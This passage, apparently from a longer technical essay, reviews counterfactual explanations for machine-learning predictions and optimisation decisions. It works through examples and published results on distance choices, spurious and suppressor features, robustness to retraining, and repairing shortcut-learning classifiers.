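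Experiments by Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues also suggest that the absolute criterion can be hard to meet. In one of their problems, a linear model predicted the rewards of 16 items from as few as two features, and an optimiser chose which items to take. The researchers derived the alternative decisions from the true rewards of other cases. With very few features, the predicted rewards couldn't vary in enough independent ways to make some of these decisions optimal. Some absolute searches therefore ran to the limit of 6,000 steps because no absolute explanation existed. In the newsvendor experiment, an absolute explanation always exists, because the model produced the alternative decision from the alternative context, which makes that context a valid absolute explanation.

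### A worked example with three orders

The following example is not in Forel and colleagues' paper, but it produces the same pattern with numbers small enough to check by hand. A model predicts the demand for three products from two relevant features, $a$ and $b$, and a spurious feature, $s$:

$$y_1 = a + 0.2s, \qquad y_2 = b - 0.2s, \qquad y_3 = a + b + 0.3s.$$

The cost is the sum of the squared differences between the orders and these predictions, so the best decision is to order exactly the predicted amounts. In the original context, all three features are 0 and the current decision is (0, 0, 0). In the alternative context, all three are 1, which gives the alternative decision (1.2, 0.8, 2.3).

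For an absolute explanation, all three predictions have to match the alternative orders:

$$a + 0.2s = 1.2, \qquad b - 0.2s = 0.8, \qquad a + b + 0.3s = 2.3.$$

Subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves $0.3s = 0.3$, so $s = 1$ and therefore $a = b = 1$. The only absolute explanation is the alternative context itself.

For a relative explanation, the alternative orders only have to cost no more than ordering nothing:

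$$(y_1 - 1.2)^2 + (y_2 - 0.8)^2 + (y_3 - 2.3)^2 \le y_1^2 + y_2^2 + y_3^2.$$

The squares of the predictions cancel out, which leaves $1.2y_1 + 0.8y_2 + 2.3y_3 \ge 3.685$. In terms of the features, this is

$$3.5a + 3.1b + 0.77s \ge 3.685.$$

The required change is about 1.05 if only $a$ changes, 1.19 if only $b$ changes, and 4.79 if only $s$ changes. Under L1, changing several features together can't make the total change smaller than changing $a$ alone, so the nearest relative explanation changes only $a$.

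| Explanation | Change in $a$, $b$, $s$ | L1 distance | Relevant share | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | (1.05, 0, 0) | 1.05 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Absolute | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.82 | 1 |

In the context given by the relative explanation, the system would order about (1.05, 0, 1.05). In that context, the alternative decision costs the same as ordering nothing, and both are far from optimal.

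Changing the example in four ways shows what the result depends on.

**The model ignores the spurious feature.** If we remove $s$ from all three formulas, the alternative decision is (1, 1, 2). The absolute criterion then requires $a = b = 1$ and the relative one requires $a + b \ge 1$. Neither nearest explanation changes $s$, as the proof implies. The relative explanation is no longer unique, because $a$ and $b$ are now equally effective.

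An absolute explanation can change a spurious feature substantially even if the model barely uses it, which may be another reason why more data didn't help in the newsvendor experiment. For example, if we divide the three coefficients of $s$ by 100, the absolute criterion still requires $s = 1$, because the same subtraction gives $0.003s = 0.003$. Under the relative criterion, a change in $s$ is then about 500 times less effective than the same change in $a$.

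If the coefficients stay the same but the alternative context keeps the original spurious value, so that $a = b = 1$ and $s = 0$, the alternative decision is (1, 1, 2). The only absolute explanation is then $a = b = 1$ with $s$ unchanged, even though the model uses $s$. Noise enters the absolute explanation through the alternative decision, so Forel and colleagues' random alternative contexts made it hard for absolute explanations to avoid noise.

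Suppose an order still counts as optimal if it is within some tolerance $t$ of the predicted demand. The nearest absolute explanation then changes $s$ by only $1 - 10t$. With a tolerance of 0.05, $s$ changes by 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the nearest absolute explanation is (1.3, 0.9, 0), which doesn't change $s$. The change in $s$ therefore depends on both the number of conditions and how exactly the decision has to meet them.

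### How far the explanations moved

Forel and colleagues also measured the average L1 distance of each type of explanation without spurious features. The table gives their results for forests of 100 trees, with the relative distance before the slash and the absolute distance after it.

| Decision problem | 50 observations | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | 0.30 / 0.88 | 0.37 / 1.09 | 0.27 / 0.82 |
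| Shipments | 0.28 / 0.67 | 0.21 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.59 |
| Shortest path | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Shortest path, conditional value-at-risk | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.05 |

In the newsvendor problem, absolute explanations were about three times as far away as relative ones. The gap was similar for ten nearest neighbours, at 0.88 to 1.12 for absolute explanations and 0.37 to 0.44 for relative ones. Doubling the number of trees made little difference.

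For comparison, the average L1 distance between two random newsvendor contexts is 2.26. The absolute explanations therefore covered less than half of the distance to the alternative context on average, although their direction was almost exactly toward it. The 40 conditions thus left considerable room, and the exact matching in the three-order example overstates how strict they are. If there was similar room after Forel and colleagues added the noise, it evidently wasn't enough to keep the spurious features out of the absolute explanations.

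The shipment problem, where the main decision is how much to produce at each of four warehouses, also had a large gap between the two criteria, but the shortest-path problems had almost none. Forel and colleagues don't say whether they left tied tasks out of these averages. If they included them, the zeros from ties make the distances in the shortest-path rows too small. But ties affect both criteria about equally, so they don't explain why the gap is so small.

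The sparsity results also come from shortest paths. The table shows how many features the explanations changed on average, with 500 past observations.

| Features in the context | Changed by relative explanations | Changed by absolute explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Relative and absolute explanations were about equally sparse. Relative explanations changed more features in only one row, which is also the least reliable because the paper prints 2.8 of 5 features as 43%, when it is 56%. If the percentage is right, the number of features should be about 2.2.

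These results show that absolute explanations aren't always less sparse than relative ones. Every feature in these tests was informative, so the tests can't show whether absolute explanations avoid noise.

There is probably no gap because the context has little effect on the best path. In these tests, each feature influences about half of the road segments, and its effect on a segment's cost is divided by the number of features. Each observation also adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to every segment's cost. Although the grid has thousands of possible paths, only a few are likely to be optimal in any context, which is consistent with the frequent ties in these tasks. When there are few serious competitors, beating the current decision is nearly the same as being optimal.

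So the two criteria should differ most when a decision has many parts that the context can shift separately, such as orders for 20 products. They should differ little when the context mostly determines which of a few possible decisions is made.

### Limits and later work

The experiment covers one decision problem, one type of predictor and one distance, with two spurious features out of four. The result might be different with 50 relevant features and two spurious ones, or with two relevant features and 50 spurious ones. Forel and colleagues didn't repeat the test for nearest neighbours. They also didn't compute alternative decisions from contexts that keep the original spurious values, so it is unclear how much of the noise in the absolute explanations came from how they built the tasks.

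No one appears to have published a repetition of the experiment. The paper has only eight Scopus citations, according to the research portal that lists Forel and colleagues' publications. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues didn't report a test with spurious features, and Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger used only relative explanations. The methods of Kurtz and colleagues, Engelhardt and colleagues, and Goerigk and colleagues don't change the context.

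The closest related test is in *Local MDI+* (2025), which uses a random forest and ten features, five that affect the label with decreasing strength and five that are noise. The method looks for the nearest counterfactual among the training observations rather than searching the whole feature space. Counterfactuals found using ordinary distances between observations were more similar to the original case in the noise features, while those found using distances between feature importance scores were more similar in the informative ones.

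*Local MDI+* counts similarity in the informative features as the better result. For testing which features an explanation changes, the ordinary distance seems preferable, because less of the change is then in noise features. The test can't be used to compare relative and absolute criteria, since they coincide when there are only two classes.

Varying the number of products in the newsvendor experiment, with spurious features present, would be a good test of the explanation given here. It would be fairly easy because Forel and colleagues have published their code and already varied the number of products in their timing tests. With two products instead of 20, an absolute explanation has to meet only four conditions. If the number of conditions explains the difference between the criteria, absolute explanations should change the spurious features much less than they did with 20 products, while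 relative explanations should change them about as much as before.

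## Choosing the distance and the search method

The newsvendor experiment used the L1 distance and a search that always finds the nearest explanation. Other distances and searches can give different explanations for the same model and criterion.

A linear model shows the effect of the distance most clearly. Suppose a system approves an input once the score

$$4r_1 + 2r_2 + 2s_1 + s_2$$

reaches a threshold, and the current input falls short by 5. The features $r_1$ and $r_2$ are relevant, while $s_1$ and $s_2$ are spurious features that the model has learned to use. The table lists the nearest explanation under each distance, with the changes in the order $r_1, r_2, s_1, s_2$.

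| Distance | Nearest explanation | Sum of changes | Relevant share in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| L1 | (1.25, 0, 0, 0) | 1.25 | 1 |
| L0 | (1.25, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2.5, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 5), among others | 1.25 to 5 | 1 or 0 |

Under L2, a small change to a new feature costs almost nothing, because the square of a small number is tiny. It therefore always pays to spread the change. If the score has to rise by $g$ and the weights are $w_j$, the nearest explanation changes each feature by

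$$\delta_j = \frac{g\, w_j}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

For a linear model, the L2 explanation changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it changes any spurious feature with a non-zero weight.

L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, so it is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature with the most effect per unit, which here is $r_1$. L0 distance is the number of features changed, regardless of how much each one changes. Raising $s_2$ by 5 and raising $r_1$ by 1.25 therefore both have an L0 distance of 1, and the solver may return either.

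L1 does well in this example only because the most effective feature happens to be relevant. If we measure $s_1$ in units three times as large, its weight rises from 2 to 6, and the L1 explanation then changes only $s_1$, so the relevant share drops from 1 to 0. For the L2 explanation, the same rescaling lowers the relevant share, measured with the L1 norm, from 0.67 to 0.46. L1 explanations are therefore more sensitive to a badly chosen scale.

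Limits on the features can also affect which explanation is nearest. If $r_1$ can rise by at most 1, the score is still one point short after that rise, and raising either $r_2$ or $s_1$ by 0.5 makes up the difference. The two resulting explanations are equally near under L1, although the one that raises $s_1$ changes a spurious feature.

In a forest, a change has no effect until it crosses a split, so tiny changes don't help even in an L2 search. But the choice of distance can still determine which explanation is nearest. Suppose one explanation raises $r_1$ by 1 and another raises $r_1$ and $s_1$ by 0.6 each. The first is nearer under L1 (1 against 1.2), and the second is nearer under L2 (0.85 against 1). With L2, the relative explanations in the newsvendor experiment might have changed spurious features more often.

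### Undoing needless changes

An exact search under any of these distances doesn't change features the model ignores, as the earlier proof showed, but a heuristic search may. Some heuristic methods start from a real record with the desired outcome, which usually differs from the original input in nearly every feature. Others start from a random point, where ignored features also have new values. If the search stops before it has moved the ignored features back to their original values, the explanation includes changes that don't affect the model's output.

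A simple procedure can remove them:

1. Set one changed feature back to its original value.
2. If the explanation still meets the criterion, keep the original value. Otherwise, restore the change.
3. Do the same for each of the other changed features.
4. Repeat until a full round undoes nothing.

Each change the procedure undoes brings the explanation closer to the original input under L0, L1 and L2. With $k$ changed features, the procedure needs at most $k(k+1)/2$ checks. A check under the relative criterion only compares the costs of two decisions, while a check under the absolute criterion generally requires solving the decision problem again.

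The order can matter. Suppose a heuristic search on the linear model returns (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises the score by 9 although 5 would be enough. The table shows the total rise after each attempt.

| Attempt | From first to last | From last to first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undo $r_1$: 5, keep | Undo $s_2$: 8, keep |
| 2 | Undo $r_2$: 3, restore | Undo $s_1$: 6, keep |
| 3 | Undo $s_1$: 3, restore | Undo $r_2$: 4, restore |
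| 4 | Undo $s_2$: 4, restore | Undo $r_1$: 2, restore |
| Result | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

The first result changes two spurious features and has an L1 distance of 3, while the second changes none and has a distance of 2. In both, no further single change can be undone, but both are farther than the nearest L1 explanation, which has a distance of 1.25.

It seems sensible to undo the change that contributes least to meeting the criterion first, but the result may still include a spurious feature, because $r_2$ and $s_1$ tie once $s_2$ is undone. The tester shouldn't deliberately undo the spurious features first, because that would make the method look better than it is. Someone using the method in practice doesn't know which features are spurious.

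Undoing one change at a time can also miss changes that can be undone together but not separately. Suppose a system approves an input if $r_1$ is at least 1 and $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ by no more than 0.5. The original input has zeros everywhere, and the explanation sets all three features to 1. Resetting only $s_1$ or only $s_2$ makes them differ by 1, so the procedure keeps both changes, even though the input would still be approved if both were reset. This can't happen in a linear model, because if undoing each change alone loses the approval, undoing any group of them does too.

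*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2023 paper by Emanuele Albini and colleagues, gives names to these differences. In its example, a counterfactual changes five features. The outcome flips if change 1 occurs together with either change 2 or both changes 3 and 4, while change 5 has no effect. (The printed formula refers to the features' values instead of the changes. Read that way, change 1 alone would be enough.)

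Change 1 is necessary, because undoing it always brings back the original outcome. Changes 2, 3 and 4 matter only in some combinations. Albini and colleagues call change 5 spurious, but "needless" is clearer here, because even a very informative feature can be changed needlessly.

They call a counterfactual maximally sparse if undoing any group of its changes brings back the original outcome. Two sets of changes qualify in this example: 1 and 2, or 1, 3 and 4. Undoing change 2 early leads to the set of three, while undoing change 3 or 4 early leads to the set of two. The weaker version of the definition only rules out needless changes, so changes 1 to 4 together also meet it.

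For their experiments, Albini and colleagues wrote a program that tries the possible orders of undoing changes and returns the result closest to the original input. This solves the problem with the order, but the program stops following an order as soon as the outcome reverts, so it can still miss pairs of unnecessary changes.

They tested the effect of the trimming on gradient-boosted trees for two loan datasets and the Adult census data. The counterfactuals for each case were the 100 nearest training records with the other outcome. When features were ranked by how often the counterfactuals changed them, the correlation between the rankings before and after trimming ranged from 0.03 to 0.77. For rankings based on Shapley values, which divide the effect on the model's output among the features, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.84.

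Without trimming, how often counterfactuals change a feature can be a very poor guide to whether that change is needed to alter the model's prediction. Real records used as counterfactuals are an extreme case, though, because two people rarely match on most features. Some of the difference may also come from choosing one minimal set of changes over another, rather than from removing needless changes.

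### Tests on classifiers

In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) ran an early test with random features. They trained a random forest on artificial data with two classes, three informative features and three random ones. They generated the explanations with NICE, a heuristic method that builds counterfactuals from training examples.

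The paper's own method, CounterShapley, then divided the resulting change in the model's score among the changed features. A feature got zero if the counterfactual didn't change it or if changing it never affected the score. The table shows how often each feature had nonzero importance, with two popular attribution methods for comparison.

| Feature | CounterShapley | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
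| Informative 1 | 83.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Informative 2 | 35.53% | 100% | 100% |
| Informative 3 | 31.34% | 100% | 100% |
| Random 1 | 4.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Random 2 | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Random 3 | 3.19% | 100% | 100% |

The CounterShapley percentages add up to 166%, so the average explanation had about 1.7 features with non-zero importance. The random features account for about 9% of the total, whereas a search that chose features blindly would have made half of its changes on them. Between 7% and 15% of the explanations gave a random feature some importance, depending on how often two random features appeared in the same explanation.

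The results for SHAP and LIME are better than they look. Both methods score every feature and gave the random features less importance than the informative ones. Meulemeester and colleagues attribute the importance that the random features still received to the forest, whose predictions did depend on them.

They also tested a small decision tree that split on only three of its five features. CounterShapley and SHAP always gave the other two zero importance, while LIME gave them some in every explanation. But CounterShapley gives zero importance to a feature the tree ignores even if the counterfactual changes it, so this result doesn't show whether NICE changed those features.

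The results for the forest are encouraging, but they come from one small dataset. Meulemeester and colleagues report how often a feature mattered but not how far it moved, so we can't calculate a relevant share. With only two classes, the test also can't distinguish the relative criterion from the absolute one.

The simulation in *Local MDI+*, with five informative and five noise features, shows the limits of searching only among existing records. All ten features are continuous, so any two records differ in all of them, and every counterfactual changed all five noise features. The changes were smaller with ordinary distances than with distances between importance scores, which give little weight to noise features because their importance is close to zero. If a search ignored a noise feature completely, that feature's value would change by 1.13 on average, the typical gap between two draws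 from a standard normal distribution.

The procedure for undoing changes would help with both kinds of distance, since most of the changes to noise features are probably unnecessary. *Local MDI+* doesn't apply it. On six real datasets, the paper's importance scores led to nearer counterfactuals than the scores from three other methods. On a spam dataset, for example, the average L1 distance was 15.2, compared with 18.7 to 21.1 for the other methods. However, the comparison leaves out the obvious baseline of choosing the record with the smallest L1 distance, which no other choice of record can beat.

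### When the nearest explanation depends on the random seed

In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) used exact L1 searches to explain random forests trained on eight real datasets. They compared each feature's average change with its permutation importance. The two were very similar on all eight datasets, and unimportant features mostly stayed the same. Some of the exceptions came from restrictions on the search, such as an age group that could only increase.

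This is good evidence that exact explanations change the features the model uses, but not that those features matter in the real world, because permutation importance describes the model and none of the datasets had features known to be noise. The result is also an average over many cases. A single L1 explanation may change just one feature, and which one can vary because different cases lie close to different splits.

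Forel and colleagues then trained each forest again on the same data with new random choices and checked whether the old explanations still worked. Only 17% did on a dataset of spam emails with 57 continuous features, compared with 92% on the Compas criminal-justice data, which has five features. The rate was below 50% on five of the eight datasets. Using 400 trees instead of 100 raised the rate on the spam data only to 24%.

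In a random forest, the nearest explanation lies just past the point where half of the trees vote for the desired class, so retraining can reverse the outcome by changing a few votes. Forel and colleagues therefore required a larger majority. By their formula, an explanation for a forest of 100 trees needs about 59 votes to have a 95% chance of remaining valid after retraining. This worked on every dataset except the spam data, which needed a stricter version, and the explanations were only slightly farther from the original input.

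The number of changed features varied with the required majority, but it wasn't always large. In an example from German credit data, even a highly robust explanation changed only a small subset of the features. When the changed features had discrete values, raising the required majority sometimes had no effect, because the existing change already met the higher requirement. Explanations tended to be both sparse and robust on datasets with a few very important features.

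A larger majority can also make the counterfactual change a spurious feature. In the linear example, suppose $r_1$ can rise by at most 1.25 and the score has to rise by 6 instead of 5. A second feature then has to change, and $s_1$ is as effective as $r_2$.

Retraining on the same data is a weak test of whether robust explanations avoid noise. Every new forest is trained on the same chance patterns, so a split on noise may well recur. A better test is to add new observations before retraining, which Forel and colleagues also did by training the first forest on 80% of the data and the second on all of it. The basic version of their method then reached its robustness targets on five of the eight datasets. Two of the three failures were on the smallest datasets, with 395 and 1,000 observations, where chance patterns are likely to be strongest.

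### Sparse explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can change only relevant features and still be useless. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues found this with maps from the computer game Warcraft. A neural network predicts how hard each part of a map is to cross, and an optimiser finds the easiest path from the top left to the bottom right. Each map is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers.

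Searching for explanations by changing the pixel values directly produced maps that looked the same as the originals but led to different paths. The differences between the maps were visible only when magnified ten times. Such maps are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that alter a model's output without meaningfully changing what the input shows.

The linear model suggests why. If 27,648 inputs have equal weights, an L2 explanation changes each by only 1/27,648 of the change a single input would need by itself. All the changed pixels may be part of the terrain, so the relevant share could be perfect, but the user still learns nothing about terrain from the explanation.

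To avoid this, Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues search with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress each map into 64 numbers and then rebuild it. The search changes these numbers instead of the pixels. A penalty keeps their Euclidean norm close to 8, which is typical of 64 standard normal values. They also trained the autoencoder to preserve the predicted costs, because otherwise rebuilding a map could by itself change the best path.

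In tests on 40 absolute explanations, the penalty made the explanations more plausible by two measures based on how well an autoencoder could rebuild them. But changing one of the 64 numbers can alter many pixels at once, so the explanations are no longer sparse in the original features. In a test with spurious features, counting how many of them changed would therefore be of little use, and measuring how much they changed would be more informative.

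Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *S-CFE*, tried to find counterfactuals that are plausible and change few pixels. Their example is a handwritten 9, changed so that a classifier reads it as a 4. Requiring only few changed pixels produces something like an adversarial example, and requiring only plausibility produces an unrealistic digit. With both requirements, the changes are small and the result looks like a 4.

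Their method favors counterfactuals that are close to the original example, belong to the desired class and have a high estimated density of similar examples in that class. It also limits how many features can change. After each step, the search keeps the most useful changes up to that limit and resets all other features to their original values. The table compares two older methods with a version of this one that estimates density using a mixture of normal distributions.

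| Data and method | Features changed | L2 distance | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, S-CFE | 2.00 | 2.91 | 1.12 |
| Housing, DCFE | 6.86 | 3.50 | 1.27 |
| Housing, CEM | 2.99 | 2.93 | 1.36 |
| Digits, S-CFE | 25 | 6.74 | 1.21 |
| Digits, DCFE | 118 | 8.06 | 1.32 |

An outlier score near 1 means a result resembles real data, and a score above 1.5 suggests it is an outlier. S-CFE did best on all three measures here, although its L2 distance on the housing data was almost the same as CEM's.

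The trade-off between sparsity and distance was clearer in a test with linear classifiers. On wine data, the S-CFE variants changed one feature and had L2 distances of about 2.1, while an older method changed 1.37 features on average and had a distance of 1.39. This fits the linear example, where spreading the change across features shortens the L2 distance. Sadiku and colleagues had first combined the original features into eight new ones, so changing one combined feature can mean changing many of the original ones.

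People may not want the fewest possible changes. According to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, the finding that people preferred two or three changed features to one comes from a single research group at the University of Ulm, which published its studies in 2020. The earlier user studies that found benefits from counterfactuals used only explanations with one change, so they couldn't compare different numbers of changes. Two or three changes is a reasonable target, but little evidence supports it.

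Allowing a second change can also add a spurious feature to the explanation. If we use L2 on the linear model and allow only one change, the nearest explanation raises $r_1$ by 1.25. If we allow two, it raises $r_1$ by 1 and either $r_2$ or $s_1$ by 0.5. Both options are equally distant, so the limit of two changes doesn't determine which one the user sees.

Sparsity limits how many features change but doesn't control which ones. If only one feature changes, it could be the last digit of an application number or a suppressor variable. To control which features change, a developer can penalize some changes more heavily or forbid them. But this requires knowing beforehand which features are relevant, which may be unknown outside a test.

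## When the model itself relies on the spurious feature

An exact search with a sensible distance can still return an explanation that changes a spurious feature, because the model may use that feature. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the explanation wrong.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) think an explanation has to describe the model. If an image classifier relies on the background, the counterfactual should change the background so that people can see the flaw. They would rather have a poor image that reveals the features a classifier uses than a realistic one that doesn't. They also repeat the warning, from Swartout and Moore's 1993 criteria for explaining expert systems, that a misleading explanation is worse than none.

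In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) propose a "statistical association property", under which a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature and the outcome are statistically dependent. They want this because people act on explanations. A radiologist may reject a good cancer classifier after seeing that it used something unrelated to cancer, and a scientist may look for a link that doesn't exist. They wrote the property for methods that score features, but they list counterfactual explanations among the methods that violate it.

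The first view suits an audit. If a lender's model responds to the last digit of the application number, an auditor who sees only explanations about income will miss the problem. The second view suits someone who wants to use the model to learn about the world. Either view can suit advice to a person, who may want a different decision or a different outcome. For the earlier applicant on £43,000, a last digit of 2 would have secured the loan but wouldn't have made repayment any more likely.

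Bender and colleagues also require the model to respond strongly to the change, because they don't want explanations to report every quirk of a model. They test this by training a second model to imitate the first and checking whether the second model's answer changes too. An explanation that works only because it crosses a chance split in one decision tree might well fail that test.

The statistical association property is too strict when an outcome depends on a combination of features. In the earlier example with two coin tosses, a method with this property couldn't mark either toss as important, even though turning over either coin always changes the outcome.

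### A suppressor variable in the best classifier

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that even the best possible classifier can rely on a feature unrelated to the label. In their example, the label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

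Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. The first feature contains the label plus noise, while the second contains only noise. The second feature is independent of the label, so by itself it predicts the label no better than chance.

But because the two noises are correlated, $x_2$ reveals part of the noise in $x_1$. The best estimate of $\eta_1$ from $x_2$ is $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. Subtracting it gives the score

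$$f(x) = x_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\, x_2,$$

and the best classifier predicts 1 when this score is positive. For one of their figures, Wilming and colleagues use $c$ = 0.8, $s_1^2$ = 0.8 and $s_2^2$ = 0.5, which makes the weights 1 and −1.01. (They rescale the weights to 0.70 and −0.71, which doesn't affect any prediction.)

The classifier should use $x_2$ because the subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.29. With these values, accuracy rises from about 87% using $x_1$ alone to about 97% using both features.

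Now take the input (1, 0), which has a score of 1. An explanation has to bring the score down to 0, the boundary between the two predictions. Under L2, each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so $x_1$ falls by 0.49 and $x_2$ rises by 0.50. Under L1, the whole change goes to the feature with the larger weight. That is $x_2$, which has to rise by 0.99, while $x_1$ would have to fall by 1. The nearest L1 explanation therefore changes only the suppressor variable. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for the nearest counterfactual gives a point that is generally not on the boundary. The changes here come directly from the weights.)

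Which feature changes under L1 depends on a difference of about 1% between the weights, so the choice of units can change the result. The standard deviation of $x_1$ is √(1 + 0.8) = 1.34, because both the label and the noise contribute to its variance, and that of $x_2$ is 0.71. If we divide each feature by its standard deviation, the weights become 1.34 and −0.72, and the informative feature changes under L1.

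| Units | Distance | Change in $x_1$ | Change in $x_2$ | Relevant share in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L2 | −0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original | L1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Standard deviations | L2 | −0.58 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviations | L1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 |

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because after scaling the weights are $\sqrt{1 + s_1^2}$ and $-c s_1$, and the first is always larger in absolute value. So in this two-feature model, L1 with scaled features never changes the suppressor variable, whereas L2 changes it whenever $c$ isn't zero.

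Scaling isn't a general solution, because one suppressor variable can help remove noise from several features at once. Suppose two informative features each consist of the label, a shared noise and their own noise, and a third feature is the shared noise alone. If all the noises are independent and have a variance of 1, the best score is the average of the first two features minus the third. After scaling, the weights are 0.87, 0.87 and −1, so the L1 counterfactual again changes only the suppressor variable.

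### Advice that cannot change the outcome

Haufe and colleagues give a medical example of a suppressor variable. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model therefore has to compare a patient's reading with what is normal at that age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, a counterfactual for a patient with a high reading might be the same patient, with the same reading, ten years older. This accurately shows a doctor how the model uses blood pressure, but it is useless as advice.

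According to Haufe and colleagues, we shouldn't expect a counterfactual that changes the model's output to change the real outcome in the same way. Manipulating a suppressor variable can't affect the outcome, and they call it irresponsible to try to change the outcome by acting on such advice.

Their argument also applies to informative features. In the two-feature example, the label affects $x_1$ and not the other way round, so lowering $x_1$ changes the prediction but not the label, just as treating a symptom may leave the disease untouched. Scaling the features gave an explanation with a perfect relevant share, but it is no better as advice, because advising someone on how to change an outcome requires knowing what causes it.

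Sometimes following the advice wouldn't even change the model's output. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $x_2$ is independent of it. The best model adds the two features and recovers $y$ exactly. A counterfactual can raise the output by 1 by raising $x_2$ by 1 and leaving $x_1$ alone, but someone could do that only by falsifying the record of $x_2$. If they really raise $x_2$ by 1, $x_1$ falls by 1 and the output stays the same.

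### Using counterfactuals to find and repair shortcuts

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data, so an explanation that changes it also satisfies the statistical association property. Such an explanation is the most useful one for an auditor. If a classifier recognises smiles by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, a relevant share near zero shows that the audit has worked.

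Bender and colleagues designed a search method for this purpose, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). It combines four techniques:

- An image generator keeps the changed images realistic.
- The search follows a smoother copy of the classifier, so that it is less likely to get stuck on small irregularities.
- After each step, the method restores the original pixels in parts of the image that don't need to change.
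- When it looks for a second counterfactual, the method blocks the changes it made in the first, which can reveal a second feature that the classifier uses.

They tested the method by using its counterfactuals to repair classifiers that had learned shortcuts. They did this with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), an earlier method that Bender helped develop. A teacher looks at each counterfactual and decides whether the image really belongs to the other class. Suppose the search makes the copyright tag bolder and the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling". The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the image goes into the training data with the label "not smiling". The classifier could rely on the tag because unsmiling faces with a bold tag were rare in the original data, and the shortcut stops working once enough of these images have been added.

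The table shows the percentage of the classifier's errors that the repair removed, measured on test data without the shortcut. Negative numbers mean errors increased. ACE, DiME and FastDiME are older search methods.

| Data and classifier | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with a tag, ResNet-18 | 69.6 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Faces with a tag, vision transformer | 30.9 | 16.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
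| Squares, where the background is the shortcut | 93.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 |
| Tissue samples, where the hospital is the shortcut | 22.0 | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 |

Counterfactuals that changed the classifier's prediction weren't always useful. On the tissue samples, DiME changed the prediction for 93% of images and SCE for only 53%, yet repairing the classifier with DiME made it slightly worse. On the faces with a tag, only 12% of DiME's successful counterfactuals for the ResNet-18 also changed the prediction of a model trained to imitate it, compared with 100% for SCE. Most of DiME's changes apparently relied on quirks of the ResNet-18's particular weights.

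*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with four other repair methods under harder conditions. Most of the datasets had only 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut feature had one value in 98% of one class and the other value in 98% of the other class, which left eight training images for each rare combination of class and feature value. In the "asymmetric" versions, only one combination was rare.

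Ordinary validation barely revealed the problem. On the symmetric tissue data, the unrepaired classifier was 99% accurate on validation images, which contained the same shortcut, but only 55% accurate on a balanced test set. The next table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut feature. The last column shows the best result among the four other methods, which had the advantage of using the true value of the shortcut feature for each image.

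| Dataset | Before repair | CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| Smiling (tag), symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| Smiling (tag), asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Blond hair (gender), asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 |
| Tissue (hospital), symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
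| Tissue (hospital), asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets. On the asymmetric tissue data, it had no effect on average accuracy, and accuracy for the worst combination fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but judging such images properly takes a pathologist.

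These results are encouraging, but Bender helped to develop both CFKD and the search method used with it, so this isn't a fully independent test. Also, the teacher in the experiments was a second classifier, trained on balanced data that a real user wouldn't have. In practice, a human expert would replace it and could have to judge up to 4,000 counterfactuals, four for each of 1,000 images.

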